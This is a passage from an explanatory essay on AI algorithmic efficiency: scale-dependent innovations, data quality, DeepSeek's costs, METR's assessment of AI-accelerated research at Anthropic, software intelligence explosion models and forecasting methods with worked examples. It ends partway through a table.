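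Mixture-of-experts, one of the "other improvements", may deserve more credit. This design saves computation by using only part of the network for each word. Gundlach and colleagues used a published estimate of a 2x gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two newer studies, which report gains of 7x at 10²² operations and 20x at 10²⁰. With 7x, the total gain would rise to about 11,800x and the Transformer's share would fall to 63%. Progress would still be concentrated, but in three innovations instead of two.

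Company insiders describe more improvements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that every leading developer regularly finds ways to save computation, often by a factor of 1.2, sometimes by 2 and occasionally by 10. It takes nearly 13 savings of 1.2x to equal one of 10x, so the rare large ones could still account for most of the total gain. Amodei guessed that the combined gain was about 4x a year. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suspects that some of this is double-counted. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, drops to 40% when it buys more chips because they need extra coordination, and then returns to 60% through clever programming. The company might record a 1.5x software gain, but an outsider who had already counted the new chips would count the same improvement twice by adding that gain. Byrnes, who says he has no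 experience of training language models, puts the gain in core algorithms since 2018 at less than 10x, excluding the Transformer itself.

### Innovations whose benefits grow with scale

The Transformer is a scale-dependent innovation, meaning one whose efficiency gain grows with the amount of training computation. So is the rebalancing of model size and text. Putting different amounts of computation into Gundlach and colleagues' formula for the rebalancing gives these savings:

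| Training computation (operations) | Saving from rebalancing |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0x |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2x |
| 10²¹ | 1.8x |
| 10²² | 3.4x |
| 10²³ | 7.3x |
| 10²⁴ | 18x |

The two rules work equally well at 10¹⁹ operations, so researchers testing at that scale would have had no reason to switch. The mistake wasted much compute only once training runs grew, which may be why researchers took two years to correct it.

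Multi-query attention, which dates from 2019, shows how an innovation can look useless at first. A Transformer has many "heads", each of which compares the current word with earlier ones. Normally, every head keeps its own notes on every earlier word. With multi-query attention, all the heads in a layer share one set of notes. The memory required is:

memory = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × words × bytes per number

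A hypothetical small model with 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 64 numbers per head needs about 37 megabytes to store its notes on 1,000 words, at two bytes per number. If the heads in each layer share one set of notes, that falls to 3 megabytes, a saving that hardly matters. A large model with 96 layers, 96 heads per layer and 128 numbers per head would need about 470 gigabytes for 100,000 words, more than five 80-gigabyte chips can hold. Sharing cuts that to about 5 gigabytes, which fits easily on one chip.

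*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a test of several innovations on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Multi-query attention did not reduce training computation, while three improvements that work at any scale together reduced it by a factor of 3.5. Developers later adopted multi-query attention in large models such as Google's PaLM. The example is imperfect because multi-query attention mainly saves memory when a model is running, so studies that count only training computation could miss its benefit at any scale.

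When an innovation's efficiency advantage grows with scale, that single innovation can look like years of steady progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if training computation grows 4.1-fold a year, the efficiency of a fixed, modern Transformer design relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. If a new design started with a tenfold advantage and followed the same pattern, its advantage would keep growing by about 63% a year even if nobody improved it further.

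| Years after the discovery | Training computation | Gain over the old design | Gain if computation had stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10x | 10x |
| 2 | 17 | 27x | 10x |
| 4 | 283 | 71x | 10x |
| 6 | 4,750 | 188x | 10x |

Comparing each year's best model with the old design would show six years of rapid algorithmic progress, although researchers discovered nothing after the first day, while comparing it with the new design would show no progress. Both measurements would be correct, so an efficiency trend means little unless readers know which method the models were compared with.

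The example also shows why a few large innovations need not cause equally large jumps. The final gain is 188x, but only a 10x gain arrives at once. The rest comes as developers build bigger computers, which takes years and is fairly easy to predict. If computation stopped growing, so would this part of the gain. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought estimates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 given the actual growth in computation, but would have risen only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations.

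The Transformer's arrival may still have been a jump. An advantage of 77x in 2017 equals about four years of progress at 3x a year, but that rate includes the Transformer's own contribution. If core algorithms otherwise improve by only about 30% a year, as Byrnes estimates for the period since 2018, the same advantage equals almost 17 years. Both figures are probably too high, because Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with a plain LSTM of a kind available in 2012, which researchers had improved on by 2017.

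The jump from a scale-dependent innovation is also larger if researchers find it late. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2023, its initial advantage would have been hundreds of times instead of 77x. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such methods can be hard to spot, since some may even make small models worse. Forethought replies that they become harder to miss as computation grows. By 2026, even a badly built Transformer might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so someone would surely have noticed. That seems right for methods that researchers try at large scale, but developers may never pay for a large test of a method that does badly in small ones.

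### How much comes from better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same web text and judged them by how well they predicted more of it, so their experiments couldn't detect gains from better data. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Developers once trained models on largely unfiltered web pages, but they now remove poor material, pay experts to write examples, and use AI models to generate text aimed at the skills they want.

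The best public test of this claim is Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They combined seven model designs and training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with seven collections of text from the same years. The oldest pair was GPT-2's design and OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest was OLMo-2, an open model, and UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered crawl of the web. They scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

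At 10¹⁹ operations, better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by 12x and better designs reduced it by 3.7x. On a log scale, data contributed about two-thirds of the separate gains. The newest design and data together gave 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years, compared with the 44x expected from multiplying the separate gains. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, too, the combined gain was about a third of the product. A forecaster who multiplies separately measured improvements could therefore overestimate progress considerably.

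Patel and Han's result is compatible with the finding that the Transformer accounts for most algorithmic progress. Their comparison starts in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it leaves out the largest innovation in the earlier study. It also measures benchmark scores, which depend more on the choice of training text than general prediction does. Together, the two studies suggest that one design change produced most of the gain from 2012 to 2023 and that data has mattered more than design since 2019, at least in small models.

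Large models may benefit less than small ones from filtered data. Patel and Han suggest that developers must choose text carefully for small models because their capacity is limited, whereas large models can learn from nearly everything. Strict filtering can even hurt a large model by leaving so little text that it has to train on the same pages dozens of times. The measured benefit of a dataset also depends on the benchmarks. Training on the Pile, a varied collection that includes computer code, patents and medical papers, gave worse results than training on the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests consisted mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

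Data improvements also seem less likely than a new design to cause a jump. Developers can add expert examples and improve their filters a little at a time, and each round of filtering leaves less to remove. The effect of AI-generated text is harder to judge. It could extend the supply of useful data well beyond what people have written, but Patel and Han did not test it.

### Testing claimed breakthroughs against the trend

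DeepSeek's models attracted wide attention because they seemed to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. By Josephson's figures, the final training run for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier, took 30.84 million, or 11 times as many. If the two models were equally good, the trend would have produced the same saving in:

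years of progress = log 11 ÷ log (gain per year)

Subtracting the five months that had passed gives the size of the jump.

| Assumed trend | Years of progress in an 11x saving | Jump above the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 2.2 | 1.8 years |
| 4x a year | 1.7 | 1.3 years |
| 10x a year | 1.0 | 0.6 years |
| 20x a year | 0.8 | 0.4 years |

Even against the slowest trend, V3 was less than two years early, and AI Impacts records a jump only when progress is at least ten years early. The comparison probably also overstates V3's gain. As Scher's critic noted, many people think Llama 3.1 405B used an unusually large amount of computation for its ability. Part of the saving also came from doing some of the arithmetic at lower precision, which lets a chip do more operations per hour. The 2.788 million chip-hours exclude the experiments that DeepSeek needed before its final run.

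V3 combined several known ideas and refinements of them. It was a mixture-of-experts model, and its attention method, derived from multi-query attention, saved memory with less loss of quality than the original. Josephson notes that V3's most effective innovations work best at large scale. DeepSeek could therefore save much computation but still needed far more than a small laboratory could afford.

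DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, is harder to test. It came close to OpenAI's first reasoning models about four months after they appeared, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much computation it used to train them. If training efficiency improves 3x to 20x a year, four months of progress would let a follower match them with 1.4 to 2.7 times less computation. Epoch AI's newsletter argues that this pace makes it less mysterious that DeepSeek caught up so quickly, especially if DeepSeek trained on the outputs of other companies' models.

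In 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported that his program nanochat could match GPT-2 for $73 of computing, compared with roughly $43,000 for the original in 2019. Only the total 600-fold fall in cost was measured, but Byrnes guesses that it is the product of 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from making better use of the chips and 8x from better data. If that guess is right, software improved 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9x a year, whereas 3x a year would have produced a gain of nearly 2,200-fold. Scale dependence predicts this slower progress for a model as small as GPT-2.

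## Whether AI-assisted research is speeding up progress

An AI system that helps with research can let its developer build the next one sooner, and the next one may help even more. Progress could become very fast this way. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines the extreme case, in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If progress still keeps accelerating, they call it a software intelligence explosion. Their argument requires only ordinary improvements that feed back into research, not a jump in ability at any point.

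### When the feedback loop accelerates

Better AI adds to research effort, but research also gets harder as people use up the easier ideas. Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to research, r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

The inputs are researchers' work and the computation they use for experiments. The value of r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of inputs. It is 2 if efficiency doubles twice a year while inputs double once, and 0.5 if inputs have to double twice for efficiency to double once.

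Once AI does all the research, gains in efficiency also increase the inputs. An algorithm that needs half as much computation lets the developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. In the simple model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, so:

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

With an r of 2, the next doubling takes 1.4 times as much research, but twice as many AI researchers are working on it, so it takes 71% as long. With an r of 0.5, the next doubling takes four times as much research and therefore twice as long. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes six.

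| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

With an r of 2, the five doublings (a 32-fold gain) take about 17 months, but with an r of 0.5 they take more than 15 years. Automation would still speed up research at first when r is low. Eth and Davidson expect that soon after full automation, a developer could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. But with a low r, progress would then slow down.

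Eth and Davidson conclude that r is probably high enough for an explosion. They estimate that efficiency has doubled about every six months, a compromise between eight months for training language models and 3.6 months for the cost of running them. The number of researchers has probably grown more slowly. This evidence is rough, because the studies they cite found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months in image recognition but every 25 days in the video game Dota. Counting only researchers also leaves out the computation used for experiments. If that grew faster than the number of researchers, r is lower than their comparison suggests.

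Computation for experiments matters for another reason, because it can't grow much in a software-only explosion. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that separates the two inputs:

pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computation for experiments)^0.45

Doubling both inputs doubles the pace, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. If a developer's capacity for experiments is fixed, this formula implies that progress accelerates only when r is above about 1.8 (1 ÷ 0.55), rather than above 1.

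Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs. If an experiment needs half as much compute whenever efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the threshold returns to 1. This is plausible for small experiments but less so for scale-dependent innovations, whose benefits appear only in large training runs.

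### METR's assessment of Anthropic

No company has automated all its AI research, but the feedback loop could already be having some effect. METR looked for evidence of such an effect inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal surveys, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and figures on training, computation and staffing. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

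METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. The main measurement is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

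The public can't see some of this progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, says the estimate was about 1.7x before METR added the latest internal models.

The confidence interval also understates the uncertainty, because it doesn't cover the choice of method. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when models from other laboratories are included. METR suggests two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, which would make 1.9x too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which could make 1.4x too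 low. For forecasting AI as a whole, 1.4x seems the safer starting point, because a single company can speed up just by catching up with others.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, mostly by assisting human researchers. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration.

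Anthropic's employees report much larger benefits. In informal polls and interviews, those using the most capable internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, about double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers these figures unreliable, according to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*. By Greenblatt's formula, 12 times as much labour with the same computation would make progress 3.9 times as fast, well above METR's estimate. Employees may be overestimating how much AI helps them, or the tasks it helps them finish may matter less to progress than those it can't speed up.

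METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, computation or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of individual bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Xataka, the removed evidence included estimates of the speed-up in training, how much progress came from computation, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models, and an analysis of several bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that its staff still disagree.

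METR's judgment still deserves some weight, because most of the staff who worked on the assessment changed their minds after seeing the internal data. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, since diminishing returns mean that inputs normally have to grow a lot just to keep progress steady. Greenblatt had also expected little acceleration, predicting a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

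### Anthropic's threshold and its reply

The exact size of the speed-up matters to Anthropic because its safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Its models cross this threshold when overall progress is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything inside its AI development.

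In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its research less than twofold. The private version, described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

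The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. After reading the November assessment, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it. Cotra works at METR, but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. She notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

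A company that has doubled its pace once might double it again, stay at the new pace or slow down, and the rise so far is consistent with all three.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy.

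### Catching up with OpenAI

A rival explanation is that Anthropic adopted a technique about a year after OpenAI did. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the release of its first reasoning models. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor, but not until late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning could be the cause in both cases.

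The best ECI score from any company has kept rising at roughly 15 points a year since the first reasoning models. It would now be rising about four times as fast as before if reasoning models had doubled the pace of the whole field in 2024 and coding agents had doubled it again in 2025. Each company seems to have sped up once, which is hard to explain if AI assistance is the main cause. OpenAI's researchers also use coding agents heavily, so OpenAI should have sped up in late 2025 as well.

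80,000 Hours objects that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started Anthropic's acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted so long. OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 weakens this objection, because it also lasted and OpenAI's coding agents were too weak at first to have caused it.

The benefits of a new training method usually run out, so AI assistance may be maintaining a pace that would otherwise have fallen at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The published scores can't rule this out, because nobody knows how fast either company would have progressed without its agents. If future scores show Anthropic's pace staying near 1.9x and OpenAI's unchanged, catching up is the simpler explanation. If both companies' models start to improve faster, AI assistance becomes much more likely to be the cause.

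### More computation for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but a developer also needs computation to test ideas before the main training run. Tadepalli argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more computation for experiments, because extra ideas are useless until tested. He calculates that accounting for this additional computation reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

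Greenblatt's formula shows roughly why. If AI doubles the effective amount of research labour and Anthropic doubles its computation for experiments to match, the pace doubles, with labour contributing 55% of the gain on a log scale and computation 45%. If the two together caused the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, labour would account for 44% of the total acceleration.

However, Anthropic may have bought some of the extra computation because its AI was producing more work to test, in which case AI indirectly caused part of computation's contribution. The distinction between AI assistance and computation still matters for forecasts, because a company can copy an AI researcher immediately but has to pay for chips and wait for them. If the supply of chips falls behind, AI assistance alone won't keep raising the pace at the same rate. Tadepalli also takes his result as a reason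 for regulators to restrict computation for research.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue more broadly that rising spending and other inputs, rather than AI assistance, could explain faster progress. This explanation works only if inputs have grown faster than before, because their earlier growth already contributed to the earlier pace. Anthropic has figures that could show whether this happened, but they aren't public.

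The next table shows how much these disagreements matter. It treats AI's contribution as a simple share of the increase in pace, so 80% of a 0.9x increase is 0.72x.

| Total pace, compared with before | AI's share of the increase | Pace with AI's contribution alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9x | 80% | 1.72x |
| 1.9x | 50% | 1.45x |
| 1.4x | 80% | 1.32x |
| 1.4x | 50% | 1.20x |

The bottom two rows are close to Greenblatt's prediction of 1.15x to 1.3x. A forecaster can therefore accept that AI is already speeding up research and still doubt that it has doubled the pace.

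Naam is more sceptical, estimating in September 2026 that the loop was 5 to 10 times too weak to cause an intelligence explosion. For example, if an explosion required every 10% improvement in AI to make research 10% faster, a loop that weak would make research only 1 or 2% faster.

Naam made his estimate before METR published its data on unreleased models, so he might now choose a higher figure. But METR's result doesn't refute him, because Anthropic's computing power was still growing during the period METR studied, and a software intelligence explosion has to continue without new chips.

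### Growth spurts

The loop could also speed up research for a while and then stall. In September 2026, Tom Cunningham and colleagues described a model of growth spurts, in which AI speeds up one component of research until another component limits overall progress.

An invented project shows how this works. Suppose programming takes 60% of the time and experiments take the other 40%. If AI speeds up only the programming:

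overall pace = 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 ÷ speed-up in programming)

Programming twice as fast makes the project 1.4 times as fast, and programming 12 times as fast makes it 2.2 times as fast. The 12-fold gains that Anthropic's employees report and METR's estimate of about 2x could therefore both be accurate. Even instant programming would make the project only 2.5 times as fast. Reaching 4x would require faster experiments too, although the climb from 1x to 2.2x might suggest that 4x was close.

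Real research is more flexible than this. A team that can write code with almost no effort but has to wait for experiments might analyse each result more thoroughly, or try ideas first on much smaller models. Such changes would raise the 2.5x limit, but probably not remove it.

The same arithmetic shows how gradual automation could lead to abrupt progress. In the next table, AI makes a growing share of research 100 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged.

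| Share of research time that AI speeds up 100-fold | Overall pace |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0x |
| 80% | 4.8x |
| 95% | 17x |
| 99% | 50x |
| 100% | 100x |

Automating the first half of the work only doubles the pace of research, but automating the last 5% multiplies it by six. If the automated share rose by the same amount every year, research would speed up gradually for most of the period and then very suddenly. The timing of the sudden speedup therefore depends on the tasks that are hardest to automate. These could lag far behind the rest. OpenAI's agents are already much better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code to run finished models.

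This is also a reason to be careful with forecasts based on the average share of automated work. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. By the table's arithmetic, going from 95% to nearly 100% could matter more than all the automation before it. The trend may also be least informative about the remaining tasks, such as choosing which ideas deserve a large experiment.

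METR's search for bottlenecks is some evidence that the current burst of progress will not end within a year. Anthropic removed much of that analysis, so readers can't tell whether METR found spare capacity in every component or did not find a clear limit.

### How growing training runs distort r

Whether progress would keep accelerating on fixed chips still depends on r, and the usual way of estimating r is biased. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) traces the bias to scale-dependent innovations. In its example, a mixture-of-experts design saves little computation when researchers discover it, but makes training four times as efficient once developers have scaled up training runs 1,000-fold. Counting the full fourfold gain as algorithmic progress would overstate what researchers could achieve during a software intelligence explosion,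 when computation would hardly grow.

Davidson gives a more typical example with made-up numbers. In 2025, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations. In 2026, it trains a new one with better algorithms and 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The company calculates from its old scaling curve that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model.

efficiency gain at 2026 computation = 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3x

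To remove the effect of the larger training run, the company should test the 2026 algorithms with the amount of computation it used in 2025. Suppose the old algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match the resulting model.

efficiency gain at 2025 computation = (2.5 × 10²⁵) ÷ 10²⁵ = 2.5x

The lower figure is the right one for estimating r because it measures what the new algorithms achieve without extra computation. How much the correction changes r depends on how fast research inputs grew that year. The next table uses logarithms as growth rates, so a 3x gain in efficiency and a 2x rise in inputs give an r of log 3 ÷ log 2, or 1.58.

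| Yearly growth in research inputs | r from the 3x figure | r from the 2.5x figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 2.71 | 2.26 |
| 2x | 1.58 | 1.32 |
| 2.7x | 1.11 | 0.92 |
| 4x | 0.79 | 0.66 |

The correction lowers r by about a sixth in every row, but it changes the prediction from an explosion to a fading boost only in the third row. The assumed growth of inputs matters more here than the correction, because assuming 4x instead of 2x halves r.

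Davidson expects the real bias to be small because he thinks AI companies compare their algorithms every few months, before training runs have grown much. He guesses that the companies use the first of his two calculations to get the 10x annual gains that people in the industry talk about.

The bias could be much larger in public estimates that cover a longer period. Forethought estimates a 21,400-fold gain for 2017 to 2025 with growth in training runs and a 155-fold gain without it. On a log scale, the second gain is about half the first, so the correction would cut r by about half. Eth and Davidson's estimate of r relies partly on an eight-month doubling time for 2012 to 2023, when training runs grew enormously. They think that doubling time is too long because it leaves out gains from later stages of training. Including those gains would raise r.

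Companies could measure the bias by training small models with each year's algorithms at the previous year's scale. Davidson asks them to publish such results. Anthropic showed METR its historical data on algorithmic efficiency, but the public version of the assessment does not include the split between computation, data and algorithms.

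## How to weigh a breakthrough against the trend

Forecasters outside the AI companies can't see the figures that would show how much of the recent pace of progress comes from better algorithms. They still have to judge how likely a breakthrough is, how likely a slowdown is, and how far each should move a forecast from the trend.

### Extrapolation, requirements and counting

The simplest method is to assume that the past rate will continue, and it is surprisingly hard to beat. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) about AI, energy, weapons and other subjects. On the 38 questions that now have answers, individuals did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Many of the questions were about slow-moving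 quantities or rare events that didn't happen, so the result is weaker evidence about a field that moves as fast as AI.

Extrapolation works badly for tasks that AI can't do yet. Erdil gives the example of a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. The inputs give roughly that result:

20% of tasks exposed to AI × 23% of those worth automating × 17.6% more output per dollar ≈ 0.8%

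Erdil considers this reasonable for slightly better language models. But if AI learned new kinds of work and the exposed share rose to 60%, the same calculation would give 2.4%.

Erdil prefers to ask what a task requires, using the human brain as proof that it is possible. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ by the age of 30. Developers can already match that computation and, for most tasks, the amount of data a person learns from. They still lack an equally good learning algorithm. Erdil reasons that evolution can't have used more than 10⁴⁵ operations to find one, and that AI researchers have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ so far. He treats each further tenfold increase as equally likely to be the one that succeeds. If researchers' total grows 1,000-fold by 2030, that covers three increases out of at least 15:

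chance of finding the algorithm by 2030 = 3 ÷ 15 = 20%

He halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, but says the true chance of human-level AI should be well above 10% because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

The weak point is the upper limit of 10⁴⁵, which comes from physics and is weak evidence of how much computation researchers need. A limit of 10⁴⁰ would raise the estimate from 20% to 30%, and a limit of 10⁶⁰ would lower it to 10%. The method is more useful for predicting which tasks AI will master first. In March 2025, Erdil expected scientific reasoning to be easier for AI than perception and movement, and the gap between AI's recent results in mathematics and in robotics fits that prediction.

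Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimated the chance of AGI from how long researchers had tried to build it, without considering how AI works. He began with Laplace's rule for estimating the chance of an event from past successes and failures. By the end of 2020, researchers had tried for 64 years without success, and the rule gives a 20% chance that they will succeed by 2036. However, it also implies that in 1956 they had a 50% chance of succeeding in the first year.

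Davidson therefore made the first year's chance, 1/X, adjustable. In the version he prefers, the result simplifies to:

chance of AGI by 2036 = 16 ÷ (X + 79)

Laplace's rule corresponds to an X of 2. An X of 100 gives a probability of 9%, 300 gives 4% and 1,000 gives 1.5%. Davidson chose this range by comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies, but nobody can observe the right value. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, which explains the method, doubts that a "first trial" has a sensible probability. When Davidson also counted growth in researchers and computation as attempts, his central estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

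Counting years also ignores partial progress. With an X of 300, six more years without AGI reduce the chance of getting it by 2036 from 4% to 2.6%, even though AI improved enormously in those years. Davidson offered his result as a starting point for forecasters to adjust with other evidence. Counting seems better suited to estimating how often breakthroughs happen, since at least a few have occurred.

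### A worked forecast

Here is an illustrative forecast of algorithmic efficiency over three years. It uses extrapolation for ordinary growth and counting for breakthroughs.

Start with the trend. If efficiency grows 3x a year, it grows 27x in three years.

Next, choose how often breakthroughs happen and how large they are. A strict count of the 14 years since AlexNet might include only the Transformer. A looser one might also include AlexNet itself and reasoning models. Suppose that each breakthrough makes algorithms 10 times as efficient and that they arrive at random. The chance of at least one is:

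1 − e^(−breakthroughs per year × years)

A rate of one breakthrough in 14 years gives a 19% chance of at least one in the next three years, calculated as 1 − e^(−3/14). At three in 14 years, the chance is 1 − e^(−9/14), or 47%.

| Breakthroughs in the next three years | Total gain | Chance, at one per 14 years | Chance, at three per 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27x | 81% | 53% |
| One | 270x | 17% | 34% |
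| Two or more | 2,700x or more | 2% | 14% |

(The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

The median is 27x at either rate, because three years without a breakthrough are more likely than not. But even at the lower rate there is a 19% chance of 270x or more, and at the higher rate there is a 14% chance of 2,700x or more. The mean is a poor summary, since at the lower rate it is 186x, which isn't a possible outcome.

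The chance of a breakthrough leaves the median forecast unchanged only over short periods. Over ten years, even an average rate of one breakthrough every 14 years gives a 51% chance of at least one, so the median forecast should include one. A 10x breakthrough equals 2.1 years of growth at 3x a year, so a milestone that needs a 1,000x gain is 6.3 years away on the trend and 4.2 years away if the breakthrough comes first.

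The definition of a breakthrough also matters. The next table assumes that smaller breakthroughs are more common and that each is exactly as large as the threshold.

| Smallest gain that counts | Assumed frequency | Chance of at least one in three years | Chance of a total gain of 270x or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Three in 14 years | 47% | 3% |
| 10x | One in 14 years | 19% | 19% |
| 100x | One in 50 years | 6% | 6% |

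Lowering the threshold from 10x to 3x makes a breakthrough more than twice as likely but a very large total gain much less likely. A common mistake would be to take the frequency of breakthroughs from a loose count and their size from a strict one. Three breakthroughs in 14 years justify a 47% chance of reaching 270x only if each was worth 10x.

One event is also very little evidence about a rate. If researchers made one breakthrough in 14 years, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate implies a chance of anywhere from 0.5% to 70% of another in the next three years. Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, would raise the estimate from 19% to 31%.

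The forecast also needs a slow case. Suppose there is a 25% chance that growth halves on a log scale, from 3x a year to 1.73x (the square root of 3), and that the slowdown doesn't affect the chance of a breakthrough.

| Growth | Breakthroughs, at one per 14 years | Total gain | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | None | 5.2x | 20% |
| Usual | None | 27x | 61% |
| Slow | One | 52x | 4% |
| Usual | One | 270x | 13% |
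| Either | Two or more | 520x or more | 2% |

The median is still 27x, but the 10th percentile falls to 5.2x and the chance of at least 270x falls from 19% to 15%. A forecast that gave only the median would be the same with or without the slowdown and the breakthroughs.

Davidson made a similar adjustment in his later takeoff report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His model of the time between AI that can do 20% of cognitive work and AI that can do all of it assumed continuous progress within the current approach, with no new paradigms and no delays in training or deployment. He widened the results by eye to allow for what the model left out. The median rose only from 2.9 to 3 years, but the 10th percentile fell from 0.8 to 0.3 years and the 90th rose from 12.5 to 20.

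The choice of trend matters more than all this. Published estimates of efficiency growth range from 3x a year to 20x or more. At 10x a year, efficiency grows 1,000x in three years without a breakthrough, compared with 270x at 3x a year with a 10x breakthrough.

### Counting the same breakthrough twice

If the 3x trend already includes past breakthroughs, the forecast above counts breakthroughs twice, because it adds new ones to the full trend. Over 14 years, 3x a year multiplies to about 4.8 million. If one 10x breakthrough was part of that, ordinary improvements contributed about 480,000x, or 2.54x a year.

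| 10x breakthroughs already in the 14-year trend | Yearly growth without them | Three years, no new breakthrough | Three years, one new breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
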